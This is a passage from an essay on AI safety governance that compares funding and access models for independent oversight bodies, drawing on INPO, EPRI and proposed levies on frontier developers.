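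A body funded by both the industry and the federal government would still need the companies' permission to see anything, and both sponsors would have to keep paying. *AI Governance* (2026), a paper on the Technology Policy Institute's website, notes that the government dismantled and repurposed the US AI Safety Institute in less than two years. If federal money disappeared, the industry would be the sole funder, and the body would lose the joint funding on which its reputation depended.

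*AI Governance* argues that industry-funded bodies tend to drift towards consensus, and therefore proposes an institute with a permanent endowment that its donors could not take back. The institute would need an endowment of slightly more than $1 billion to spend $46 million a year, at an annual spending rate of 4.5 per cent. The endowment would protect its researchers from the pressure EPRI faced in the 1990s, but it would also leave them with less bargaining power, since companies that had already paid would have no further reason to open their laboratories. The proposed institute would need less access than most because it would study companies, incentives and institutions, not the workings of particular models.

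A smaller industry-backed body focuses on children. Egypt Independent reports that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families, is launching a Youth AI Safety Institute to test AI products and set benchmarks. Parents can use its findings to choose a product, so a company may lose customers over a bad result even without a regulator.

### Evaluators, levies and users

*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on aviation and nuclear power to argue that voluntary industry bodies can play an important part in AI safety. INPO is the obvious nuclear example. An AI equivalent would judge how each developer tests models, controls access and responds to incidents. These checks matter because good research did little to protect Davis-Besse when the plant's managers ignored it.

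INPO has 300 staff and about 60 people on loan from the industry (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth*), so about a sixth of its people come from the companies it evaluates. Nuclear operators accept this because a visiting engineer can't take their customers. AI developers would be much more reluctant to admit a competitor's staff, so an AI version of INPO would need its own permanent evaluators, with strict limits on where they could work next.

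Even INPO can't assume that new companies will join. In April 2026, several nuclear startups were balking at joining, according to *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). That July, TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join. An AI body might have more trouble recruiting newcomers, since SpaceXAI and the smaller developers are already outside the FMF.

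INPO also works alongside a regulator with legal power. When a White House commission considered a similar body for offshore oil drilling in 2010, the commission's co-chairman said such a body would have to supplement strong federal regulation (Claims Journal, 2010). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has helped develop a comparable arrangement for AI, in which an industry body would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A weaker form of supervision may already exist. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that break their public promises under the White House accord. It might also be able to punish companies that break a public promise to give a joint body access.

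A levy would deal with free-riding by requiring every frontier developer to pay a small charge to the government. A public body would choose the research, much as the senators proposed for electricity in 1971. The levy could apply to developers above the FRONTIER Act's threshold, which covers those that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Companies couldn't end a study by withdrawing their dues, and the body could investigate harms that cost developers nothing. But it would depend on Congress to leave the money alone, and it would need a separate legal right to inspect models. It might also lack the engineers' daily knowledge of what goes wrong, which was Swidler's main reason for preferring an industry institute.

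EPRI itself suggests another possibility, pooling money from companies that use AI. Its SAFERai.power project has more than 25 founding members, according to the American Public Power Association. EPRI's *SAFERai.power* explains that without a shared framework every company would have to invent its own way of assessing AI. As with reactors, utilities are buying a complicated product from a few manufacturers and will suffer if it fails. They can't inspect a model's weights without the developer's consent, but a large group of buyers could make test results and incident reports a condition of purchase. The project builds on EPRI's earlier AI consortium, which Microsoft and NVIDIA helped found, so the utilities might have to ask for evidence that some of EPRI's other partners would prefer not to provide.
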